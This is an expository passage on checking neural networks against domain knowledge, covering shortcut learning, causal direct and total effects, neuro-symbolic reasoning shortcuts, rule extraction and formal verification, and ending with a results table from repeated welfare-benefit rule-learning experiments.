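# Using causal rules and domain models to debug neural networks

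## What it means to check a neural network against domain knowledge

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer sets the weights from examples, such as X-ray images with diagnoses or sentences labelled by tone, and nobody has to give it explicit facts such as what a lung is. A network can therefore predict well and still contradict things that every specialist takes for granted, and the contradiction may stay hidden until the network is used on people or pictures unlike those in its examples. Checking a network against domain knowledge means writing those things down precisely enough to compare them with what the network computes, then correcting whichever is wrong.

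### What training and testing measure

In the usual design, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out, a network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a fixed, simple function. A common choice is max(u, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. With L layers the whole network is

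f(x) = A_L σ(A_{L−1} ⋯ σ(A_1 x)),

where x is the input, each A is a table of weights and σ is the fixed function. Training changes only the A's. A loss function scores each prediction against the correct answer y, for example by ½(f(x) − y)², and the computer works out how sensitive the loss is to each weight. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over. Nothing in the procedure refers to the subject matter.

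A low loss on the training examples proves little. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* illustrates this with a straight-line model, which can never do worse on its training data than a model that predicts the same constant for every example, even if the data are random noise. So practitioners keep back some of the examples, usually a random selection, as a held-out test set and measure the error there.

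According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a network's average error on held-out examples estimates its expected error on new examples from the same source, provided that three conditions hold. The model must be independent of the test data, the examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Any larger claim, such as that the network recognises pneumonia, needs further assumptions that the test error cannot justify.

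### Overfitting and shortcuts

Overfitting, in the strict sense, means fitting peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for new data from the same source. Boston University's course notes *Generalization* show this by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to points generated from a sine curve. The training error falls with every added degree until it reaches zero, but the error on fresh points is smallest for a cubic. The more flexible curves fit accidents of the training points that do not recur in fresh points, so a held-out test set reveals the overfitting.

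A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data, often including the test data, but has no causal or logical bearing on it. A network that relies on a shortcut can therefore score well on the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored what they looked like. Shape, position, and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all predicted the label in the original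 pictures, so more pictures from the same source could not have distinguished between these three rules.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that in real datasets, the validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high during development and drops only once the network is deployed.

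Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how people gathered the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a network that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, but a photographer's signature that happens to mark only the waterbird pictures is an artefact of collection. The survey defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to anything outside the set of features relevant to the task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The relevant set depends on what the user wants, so somebody has to specify it using knowledge from outside the data. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, for example, the relevant feature would be the water rather than the beak.

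A network may not learn the right pattern even when the data contain it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights). In every application they tried, the resulting networks scored equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. Training had picked one of many networks with equally good scores more or less by chance. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that such cases require additional information specific to the task.

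Some authors also use "overfitting" to mean shortcuts. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, a method for finding the phrases that a text classifier relies on, call those phrases "overfittings". Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applies the word more broadly still, to researchers who overfit to a benchmark by building models that exploit artefacts in its data. A reader who sees that a method "detects overfitting" should therefore ask whether a held-out test set would have caught the same fault, in which case the method may save labour but reveals nothing new.

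### The forms that domain knowledge takes

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, define knowledge as validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts. Their survey catalogues many ways to write it down, of which the simplest is probably the logical rule: if A and B, then C. "If an animal is a bird, it has feathers" is such a rule, and a network that tags one photograph both "bird" and "no feathers" has broken it.

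A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) uses an example about body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). Owning dogs leads people to run or walk more miles, and more miles lower BMI, so the graph is dogs → miles → BMI. The lack of an arrow directly from dogs to BMI matters as much as the two arrows in the graph, because it means that owning dogs should make no difference to BMI when mileage is held constant.

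Experts often know not only that one variable affects another but also the shape of the effect, even when they can't give a formula for it. Kancheti and colleagues mention a rising effect (a better test score improves the chance of college admission) and U-shaped curves, which trials have found for cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure. An effect can also be zero, as when a lender requires that race have no influence on a loan decision. The lender's rule is a requirement rather than a finding about how decisions are made, but the check on the network is the same.

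Physics supplies equations for checking a network's predictions. For example, Newton's second law, F = m · d²x/dt², relates the force on an object to its mass and acceleration, so you can put a predicted trajectory into the equation and see whether the two sides agree.

*Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (2023) accepts causal graphs and relationships from experts, as well as those an algorithm has extracted from observational data. A graph extracted from the network's own training data is only a weak check on the network, because whatever distorted the data may have distorted the graph too.

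### Domain rules and behaviour rules

All the statements in the last few paragraphs are domain rules, which describe the world and are true or false regardless of any network. A behaviour rule describes what a particular network does. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a classifier of film reviews and similar texts: whenever the input contains the words "because he's", the output is "negative". This rule may describe the classifier accurately, but it is worthless as a statement about language because the phrase carries no sentiment.

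The literature uses the term "causal rule" both for facts about the world, such as that running lowers body mass, and for facts about a model, such as that the words "because he's" produce a negative prediction. Zhang and colleagues use it in the second sense. They state that their rules are meant to reflect the basis of a model's predictions and that a human reader may find them senseless as claims about cause. Kancheti and colleagues, who work with knowledge about the world, use the term "causal domain priors".

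Debugging means comparing rules that describe the network's behaviour with rules that describe the domain. A behaviour rule is evidence of a fault only when it contradicts a domain rule that there is good reason to believe.

### Measuring a network by intervention

To obtain behaviour rules, investigators have to find out what the network's output depends on, and the most direct way is to intervene. Intervening means setting a variable to a chosen value, written do(X = x), regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing what changes. This is slow and difficult in the world. To learn how a diet affects people, researchers have to assign diets at random and wait, because people who choose their own diets also differ in other ways. With a trained network, an investigator can change one number in the input, leave the others as they are, and run the network again in a moment. Kancheti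 and colleagues point out that hidden common causes, a constant concern in causal research, cannot mislead the investigator here, because everything that determines the output is among the inputs and the investigator can see all of them.

One changed input gives the effect for one case. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, define an average over many:

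ACE = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline.

The brute-force calculation sets input i to the value α in a large sample of records, runs them all through the network and averages the outputs. Repeating this for values of α across the whole range and averaging the results gives the baseline. This is slow and noisy for large inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation. One can then plot the effect against α and compare the shape of the curve with the shape an expert expects. The method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. Dogs and mileage violate that assumption. To handle such cases, Kancheti and colleagues separate direct effects, with the other inputs held fixed, from total effects, where the other inputs may respond.

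### The debugging cycle

Checking a neural network against domain knowledge is a cycle of stating the knowledge, measuring the network, comparing the two, deciding which is wrong, correcting it, and testing again. Kancheti and colleagues sketch an example that includes every step. A network predicts BMI from calorie intake, miles run and other facts about a person. Its training data cover only fit, active runners who eat a lot, so it learns that eating more goes with a lower BMI.

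Some invented figures make the mechanism visible. Let c be daily intake in thousands of kilocalories and m the miles run per week, and suppose that the truth is

BMI = 16 + 4c − 0.3m.

Suppose also that the runners eat in exact proportion to their training, so that m = 20(c − 2). Substituting the second formula into the first gives BMI = 28 − 2c. A network that ignores mileage and computes 28 − 2c is right about every runner in both the training and held-out data. It has learned a shortcut created by the way the data were selected, which is not overfitting in the strict sense. Calorie intake does affect body mass, so the network uses a relevant input but gets the direction of its effect wrong.

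Checking a neural network against domain knowledge requires stating that knowledge, for example that eating more raises BMI when exercise is held fixed. This is what D'Amour and colleagues call a "contract", an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can falsify.

For a runner who eats 3,000 kilocalories a day and covers 20 miles a week, the network predicts a BMI of 22. If we raise the intake to 4,000 kilocalories and keep the mileage the same, the predicted BMI falls to 20. Every other record shows the same drop of 2 per thousand kilocalories. Measuring this effect requires no data on people who do not run and no new BMI measurements.

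The domain rule requires the output to rise, but the network's output falls. The rule specifies only a direction, so the comparison checks only the sign of the change.

The expert must then decide where the mistake lies, because the disagreement between the network and the rule does not show this. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the same difficulty with heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. When a heatmap looks wrong to an expert, either the network or the method that drew the map may be at fault. The domain rule can also be wrong, or true only in some other context, and a rule about a direct effect cannot test a measurement of a total effect. Here the case against the network is strong, mainly because the make-up of the sample explains how the wrong sign arose. If the data had come from a broad sample of the population, with intake and exercise varying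 independently, the expert would have had more reason to re-examine the rule.

The most direct way to correct the network is to collect data on people who do not run. Where that is impossible, one can add a penalty to the loss whenever the output falls as calorie intake rises, which is roughly what CREDO, the method of Kancheti and colleagues, does. But this rule constrains only the direction of the effect, not its size. The formula 22 + c − 0.15m satisfies it and fits all the runners perfectly, yet is still wrong for people who do not run. For someone who eats 4,000 kilocalories and never runs, the true BMI in this example is 32. The original network predicts 20 and the corrected one predicts 26, so the penalty only halves the error.

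The investigator then has to test the corrected network again. The held-out runners are useless for this, since the true formula, the shortcut and the half-corrected version all score perfectly on them. The investigator needs a dedicated test set, built from the domain rule so that only a network that has learned the relevant part of the rule answers correctly. In this example, the test cases are people who eat a lot and run little. A handful of them may not be enough. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods for image classifiers and found that choosing between corrected models becomes unreliable when the validation data contain very few cases where the shortcut fails. *Predicting is not Understanding* adds that a high score on unfamiliar data can itself be an accident. For example, the half-corrected formula is off by only 0.3 at 3,000 kilocalories and 18 miles a week, so it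 would pass a test on people who run slightly less than the original runners.

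## What theory and formal proof can establish

Testing a network on a few people who eat a lot and run little can miss a fault, as the half-corrected BMI network showed. But a trained network is also a formula, and the investigator can read every weight in it. This makes it possible to answer some questions about the network exactly and to prove that some rules hold for every possible input. Other similar-sounding questions depend on facts about the world that are in neither the network nor its training data.

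### Direct and total effects

An effect is identifiable if the available information determines its value. Kancheti and colleagues prove that an input's direct effect on a network's prediction is identifiable without a causal graph, because the investigator can see every input that the prediction depends on.

Strictly, this is the controlled direct effect, one of three effects they define. Let T be the input under test, Z the inputs that T influences in the world (the mediators), and W the remaining inputs, so that the prediction is f(T, Z, W). Suppose T changes from a baseline t* to a new value t.

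- Controlled direct effect: f(t, z, w) − f(t*, z, w), where the investigator chooses the values z and w.
- Natural direct effect: f(t, Z(t*), w) − f(t*, Z(t*), w), where Z(t*) is the value the mediators would have if T were at its baseline.
- Total effect: f(t, Z(t), w) − f(t*, Z(t*), w), where the mediators respond to the change in T.

If a network computes −T + 2Z and Z is fixed at any value, raising T from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 1, so both direct effects are −1. If Z instead responds to T through the real-world relationship Z = 0.5T, it rises from 0 to 0.5 and adds 1 to the prediction, so the total effect is 0. An expert who believes that T lowers the outcome will pass this network if she means the direct effect and fail it if she means the total effect. An expert who believes that T makes no difference will do the reverse.

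The controlled and natural direct effects can differ when inputs interact. Suppose the network computes −T + 2Z + TZ instead. Raising T from 0 to 1 while holding Z at z now changes the prediction by −1 + z, which is −1 when z = 0 and +1 when z = 2. The natural direct effect is −1, because Z is 0 at the baseline, and the total effect is +0.5. Kancheti and colleagues average the controlled effect over the records, which is convenient but can hide a fault. If half the records have z = 0 and half have z = 3, the individual effects are −1 and +2 and the average is +0.5, so the network satisfies the rule "more T, higher outcome" on average but violates it for half the records.

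Domain knowledge often comes from experiments, and the effect an experiment measures depends on its design. Kancheti and colleagues imagine a randomised trial of a drug that lowers BMI and also changes how much people exercise. If the researchers get everyone to exercise enough by giving them free gym memberships, the trial measures a controlled direct effect. If they give memberships only to people who already exercise, exercise stays at its usual level and the trial measures a natural direct effect. If they give no memberships, exercise responds to the drug and the trial measures the total effect. Someone told only that "the drug lowers BMI by 2" can't tell which of the three effects to compute from the network.

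### Why data cannot supply the causal graph

The total effect depends on how the mediators respond to T, and the network's weights contain no information about that. Someone has to specify which inputs T influences and the equations that describe the influence. Kancheti and colleagues point out that the training data can't determine these, because several Markov-equivalent causal graphs can fit the same data but imply different effects.

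For example, suppose that T and Z each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. If T causes Z, the equation is Z = 0.5T + noise. If Z causes T, it is T = 0.5Z + noise. Both equations can produce the same distribution of data, and so can a hidden common cause of T and Z. For the network −T + 2Z, the total effect of raising T by 1 is 0 if T causes Z, as before. If Z causes T, changing T does not change Z, so the total effect is −1. A million more records would give a more precise estimate of the correlation, but would not help determine which variable causes the other.

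The missing information has to come from another source, such as a randomised experiment on T, the order of events, or an expert. Even when the graph is known, the proofs for natural direct and total effects assume that T and its mediators have no unobserved common cause. If the graph is unknown, an investigator can still check rules about controlled direct effects, but shouldn't present the result as a check on total effects.

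A more general result limits any attempt to recover a mechanism from observations alone. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) considers two causal models that fit all the observations but disagree about some interventions. Any answer a learning method gives about such an intervention must be wrong for at least one of the models, by at least half the difference between their predictions. If certain combinations of inputs never occur at the source of the data, collecting more examples does not reduce this minimum error. The paper is a preprint, and its authors disclose that they used generative AI as an aid for the proofs, but the idea behind the proof of this result is simple enough to check by hand.

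Their example uses pictures of three handwritten digits. One digit, the pointer, selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training pictures, large digits were close to red and small digits close to green. Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 such pictures made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers broke the intended rule in 26% of cases, because the networks had learned to rely on ink colour. More training data reduced this error only when it included digits with mismatched colours. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3% as the training set grew.

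### Confounding and overfitting in linear models

Overfitting and misleading correlations are different faults, and a held-out test set reveals only overfitting. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, nevertheless describes a setting in which the two have the same mathematics. The outcome is a weighted sum of many inputs plus an error term, Y = Xa + E, and the analyst wants the true causal weights a. The usual least-squares estimate is

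â = a + X⁻¹E,

where X⁻¹ is the (pseudo)inverse of the table of inputs. The term X⁻¹E is the mistake. In a small sample it arises because the inputs and the error happen to correlate by chance, and that is overfitting. If an unobserved common cause, or confounder, affects both the inputs and the error, the mistake persists even with unlimited data.

Regularisation reduces overfitting by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. For example, ridge regression minimises ‖Y − Xa′‖² + λ‖a′‖², where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty works the same way whatever caused the error in the weights. Janzing proves that if the confounding comes from many independent sources mixed at random, the relevant quantities have the same probability distribution as in the overfitting case, so the penalty reduces the error from both.

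Intuitively, a random error vector in a high-dimensional space is very likely to be nearly perpendicular to the true weights, so adding it makes the estimate too long, and shrinking the estimate helps on average. With a single input there is no such tendency. If the true weight is 1, shrinking helps when confounding raises the estimate to 2 but hurts when confounding lowers it to 0.5.

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation: they repeatedly hold back part of the data and keep the λ that predicts it best. This doesn't help against confounding, because the held-back data are confounded too. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the direction of the estimated weights and sets λ to match. He compared this method with two trivial baselines, no regularisation and setting every weight to zero, on simulated data with 30 inputs and 1,000 confounded examples. With ridge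 regression, his method clearly beat both baselines in 69% of runs and did clearly worse than at least one of them in 8%. For cross-validated ridge regression, the figures were 8% and 56%. On real measurements from an optical device with a known confounder, his method substantially improved three of twelve cases and made none worse.

Later work supports the direction of the advice. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) shows that, in a simple linear model, an analyst who wants causal weights never does best with a zero or negative penalty, provided that the process behind the inputs is independent of the process behind the outcome. This result settles a conjecture of Janzing's.

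Janzing asks readers not to quote his claim without its strong assumptions. He extends it to non-linear models, but only when the class of functions is limited relative to the number of confounding sources, and the bound depends on unobserved quantities. The extension probably doesn't cover large neural networks. The BMI example shows another limit. Leaving the runners' mileage out of the model acts like confounding, and it gave calorie intake a slope of −2 when the true slope was +4. A penalty on that slope alone would pull it towards 0 but could never make it positive.

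### Reasoning shortcuts

In the examples so far, each input was a measured quantity. Many domain rules concern things like pedestrians, which a network has to find in an image before any rule can apply. Neuro-symbolic predictors use a network to turn the image into concepts, then a logical formula to turn the concepts into a label. The label therefore always follows from the concepts by the rule. But *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that the training data usually give the correct labels but not the correct concepts, so the network can learn concepts with unintended meanings.

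Under the rule "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian", a network that reports every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light still stops in exactly the right cases. "Red or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red", so testing on pictures labelled only "stop" or "go" cannot reveal the swap, even if the network never saw those pictures in training. Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut and characterise it as an unintended optimum of the learning objective. The loss is already as low as it can go, so longer training does not push the network to correct the swap.

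A scene can contain a red light, a pedestrian, both, or neither. Suppose the network assigns the same combination to all scenes of one kind. To get every label right under this rule, it must assign "neither" to empty scenes, but it can assign any of the three non-empty combinations to each of the other three kinds. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments with perfect labels, only one of which is correct.

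The other 26 do no harm as long as the car only applies this one rule. But suppose an ambulance reuses the same network with a different rule that lets it pass red lights but requires it to stop for pedestrians. If the network has swapped the two concepts, the ambulance stops at red lights and drives on when there is a pedestrian.

Extra labels or rules exclude reasoning shortcuts when only the intended reading fits all the labels and rules. In this example, we can check each remedy by counting the readings that still fit.

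- A second rule, "sound the horn if and only if there is a pedestrian", with labels for the horn, forces the network to report pedestrians correctly. Four readings survive, because the network may still report red lights wrongly whenever a pedestrian is present.
- Labels for both concepts, on at least one scene of each non-empty kind, leave only the correct reading. Labels on scenes that contain both a red light and a pedestrian leave nine, including the swap, which gets those scenes right.
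- Requiring that one can reconstruct the scene from the concepts rules out readings that merge different scenes. Six survive, again including the swap, since exchanging two names loses no information.
- Two separate detectors, one that receives only the traffic light and one that receives only the road, leave just the correct reading, with no concept labels at all. But somebody has to know where in the image each thing appears.

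These counts assume that the network is consistent within each kind of scene, which real networks often are not. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, also discuss limits of reconstruction and concept labels as remedies, and Marconato and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that reasoning shortcuts are difficult to deal with. The introduction *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of these shortcuts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* presents a less ambitious method, which makes the predictor indicate which concepts the labels do not determine, so that people can focus their annotation on those concepts.

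### Extracting rules exactly

To prove something about a network, one first has to state it exactly. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a behaviour rule for a network N as

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)),

where φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the output. The rule holds if no input satisfies φ while the output violates ψ. A simple rule uses ranges: "if daily intake is above 3,500 kilocalories and mileage is below 5, the predicted BMI is above 25". A rule about direction compares two inputs: "if two people differ only in that one eats more, the prediction for that person is at least as high". Wurm reduces the comparison to the simpler form by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one network that takes in both people.

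One way to obtain such rules is to read them off the weights. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate this with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each option is an input that equals 1 if it applies and 0 if not. Two hidden units compute

n₁ = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5),

n₂ = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5),

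and the network answers "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. For a big or medium red tomato, both units equal 1. For a small red tomato both equal 0, and the same goes for every yellow one. So the network calls a tomato ripe exactly when it is red and not small. Anyone who has grown cherry tomatoes can see what is wrong with that, and needs no test data to do so.

The algorithm relies on each unit being a linear formula within certain regions of the input. It lists these regions for the units in the first hidden layer, then combines the lists layer by layer up to the output. The resulting rules agree with the network on every possible input. The algorithm accepts only categorical inputs, so for a census dataset Lal and Mithal divided each numeric feature into three ranges. Their network had two hidden layers, of six and three units, but the algorithm still produced 12,802 rules for the positive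 answer. Dropping every rule that matched no training example left 553, which agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases.

The cases that a network gets wrong matter most for debugging, and a shortened list of rules can misrepresent the network on those cases. On a dataset about the acceptability of cars, the shortened rules agreed with the network on 94.5% of all test cases but on only 53.8% of its errors. A decision tree trained to imitate the network agreed with it slightly more often overall (95.1%) but less often on its errors (38.5%). The network was 96.2% accurate, so the figures for errors are based on few cases. They still suggest that an approximate description can match a network on almost all inputs but often differ from it on the inputs it gets wrong.

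### Proving one rule at a time

A verifier only has to prove or disprove the rule in question, so it doesn't need a full list of a large network's rules, which nobody could produce. For example, a verifier might check the rule "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, then g(x) ≤ 1" for the small network g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). A quick method is to bound each term separately. Since max(0, x) lies between 0 and 2 and max(0, x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, g(x) must lie between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove the rule. Splitting the range at x = 1 gives a tighter bound. When x is between 0 and 1, g(x) = x, which is at most 1. When x is between 1 and 2, g(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the rule for every number in the range, whereas testing could check only finitely many of them.

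Each unit of this type may require a split, so a network with k of them can need up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these splits as the main obstacle, since everything else in such a network is linear and easy to handle. *Reluplex* (2017) introduces a solver that postpones the splits. It works through the linear part first and can often ignore many units altogether. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound and complete, which means its proofs are correct and, given enough time, it will settle any rule of the kind it accepts.

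Reluplex verified safety properties of the neural networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. These networks were about ten times as large as those that earlier methods could handle. ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are a few quantities, such as distance and speed, and an engineer can write φ directly in terms of them.

Wurm shows that checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete, both for networks built from max(0, u) units and for purely Boolean ones, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of current software. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out violations without a search that may grow exponentially. Checking whether a set of range rules contradicts itself is at least as hard, which matters to an expert who has written several dozen. These are worst cases, and particular networks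 may be much easier.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the problems that verifiers now attempt. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding and splitting much as in the small example above, but runs on graphics processors and computes far tighter bounds. ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks. The largest network the paper describes is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, though a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that the tools can solve the problem posed about it. Transformers are so hard to verify that the proposers of a vision transformer benchmark cut their models down to two or three layers, and these models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

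The content of the rules matters as much as the size of the network. Most of the image benchmarks test robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels do not change the label. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water could pass, because small changes to the pixels leave the water in place. Rules from domain knowledge appear mainly where the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, along with monotonicity and if-then rules to check them against. Another benchmark, for electricity grids, includes a check of how far a network's predictions violate the law that power must balance at each node.

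### Certificates from selected interventions

A domain rule about shape and colour has no obvious φ, because few people could write "the digit is a 7" as a condition on pixels. Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a compromise between testing and proof. They start with all the candidate descriptions of what the network uses that fit the observed pictures. Then they look for an edit, such as recolouring a digit, for which two candidates predict different outputs. They run the network on the edited picture and discard the candidates that predicted wrongly. They stop when no edit within a set limit distinguishes the remaining candidates. If the true description was among the original candidates, every remaining one matches the network on all permitted edits, within a small tolerance, including edits they never tried.

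Across 15 networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. The researchers could check the certificates exhaustively, and the certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included the truth.

They also built three networks with a bypass, so that setting a unit that every candidate relied on did not change the output. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit, up to 97% of runs ended with a void certificate and no warning. The procedure tests only where the candidates' predictions differ, and here the predictions were all wrong in the same way. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the void certificates. An investigator who uses targeted tests should therefore also run some random ones.

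### What follows from a violation or a proof

A violation is easier to trust than a proof. In the competition, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so when two tools report different results, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it for the organisers to run. Rounding complicates this check, because proofs often assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Ladner and colleagues accept a violation that holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but do not treat it as refuting another tool's proof.

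One violation is enough to show that the network does not always obey the rule, but it does not show that the rule is right or that the offending input could ever occur. If Z always equals 0.5T, for example, the input T = 1 and Z = 0 never occurs, and a wrong direct effect there does no harm until that relationship changes. A violation also does not identify its cause. A curve may bend the wrong way because the network overfitted to a stray training point, relies on a shortcut, or had no data in that region. Telling these causes apart requires comparing training and held-out error or checking how the data were collected.

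A proof covers every input that satisfies φ, but it is only as informative as the rule. Wurm observes that a network with constant output obeys every monotonicity rule. The half-corrected BMI formula provably rises with calorie intake for every possible person but is still wrong for people who never run. An overfitted network can also pass, because a monotonicity rule excludes curves that dip to fit a stray point but allows curves that rise too steeply to fit one.

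Adding more rules excludes more networks, but Wurm proves that no finite set of rules about ranges, or about linear combinations of inputs, determines the numerical output of a non-constant network built from max(0, u) units. Wurm picks a small box of inputs in which the output varies and shifts the values around inside it, which yields a different network that still obeys every rule. This result does not apply to Lal and Mithal's networks because they have finitely many possible inputs and only two possible outputs.

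Rule violations and proofs concern only the network's inputs and outputs. If the network has swapped red lights and pedestrians, one can correctly prove that the car stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian", but the proof will actually be about red lights. Only labelled examples can show whether the outputs mean what their names suggest, and how often the predictions are right for people the network has not yet encountered.

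## Experiments in which the true rule is known

It is much easier to judge whether a network has learned a rule if you already know the rule. In real applications nobody knows it completely, which is often why people train a network. Some researchers therefore write down a rule, generate cases that obey it, and train a network on the cases without giving it the rule. Then they examine whether the network has learned the rule or only how to get most of the answers right. Because the rule determines every label, the labels are all correct, and any disagreement between the network and the rule is the network's error. The researchers can also generate kinds of cases that would rarely turn up by chance.

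### A fictional welfare benefit

An early example comes from Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*. He invented a benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. being of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
2. having paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
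3. being married to the patient;
4. not being absent from the UK;
5. having no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. living within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

The sixth condition is an odd policy, but it represents a type of rule that is hard to learn because the effect of distance reverses depending on another fact. In the first condition, sex matters only for people between 60 and 65.

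Each record contained the twelve relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers. Half of the 2,400 training cases qualified. The rest were split into six equal groups, each designed to fail a different condition, with the other facts filled in at random. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, which correctly classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases.

He then tested the first condition separately, using applicants of both sexes who met the other five conditions and whose ages ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The output of a network that had learned the rule would jump from 0 to 1 at age 60 for women and 65 for men. But the networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have paid the benefit even to young children. The three-layer network's output did change with age, but it switched far too early, and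 the switches for men and women were 15 years apart rather than five. This network was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test. When Bench-Capon varied the distance and the type of patient in the same way, all three networks classified every applicant as eligible.

Bench-Capon shows how a network can ignore two of six conditions and still be right 99% of the time. In his example, the network applies four conditions correctly and assumes that everyone meets the other two. Of 1,200 unqualified applicants, 800 were generated to fail one of the four known conditions. The other 400 were generated to fail an ignored condition, but their remaining facts are random, so they have roughly an even chance of failing each known condition too. About 200 of them fail the first known condition, 100 of the rest fail the second, 50 the third and 25 the fourth, which leaves about 25 mistakes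 in 2,400 cases.

The networks did just as well on new cases from the same source, so the fault isn't overfitting, and a larger held-out test set would only have confirmed the 99%. Bench-Capon exposed the fault by testing the networks on unqualified applicants who failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that ignored two conditions but applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83%, so these networks must also have applied some of the other four imperfectly.

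He also tried to find the conditions without using his knowledge of them. He trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as its input and the 64 facts as its outputs, and ranked the facts by how far the outputs moved from a neutral 0.5. Marriage and absence from the UK ranked highest, but two of the irrelevant numbers ranked above sex, and distance and type of patient did not stand out. Someone who did not know the rule would have had no reason to test those facts together.

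### Repair by choosing the training cases

One remedy is to train on data in which every unqualified applicant fails exactly one condition, so that a network that ignores a condition gets a sixth of the unqualified applicants wrong. When Bench-Capon retrained his networks on such cases, the one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two scored about 98% on single-failure cases and still scored 99% on the original test. They now had the correct five-year gap between the sexes, but they placed the age thresholds at 45 and 50, fifteen years too early. Their output switched at a distance of around 40 miles.

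Neural networks and computers have improved a great deal since 1993, so the failure might have been due to old software or too few cases. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the study with modern tools, using both 2,400 and 50,000 training cases and averaging over 50 runs. They also scored the networks on separate test sets for the age and distance conditions. The table below shows their results for networks with one hidden layer, in per cent. The last row gives the score for calling everyone eligible.

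| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, random further failures | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400, single failures | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000, random further failures | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000, single failures | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
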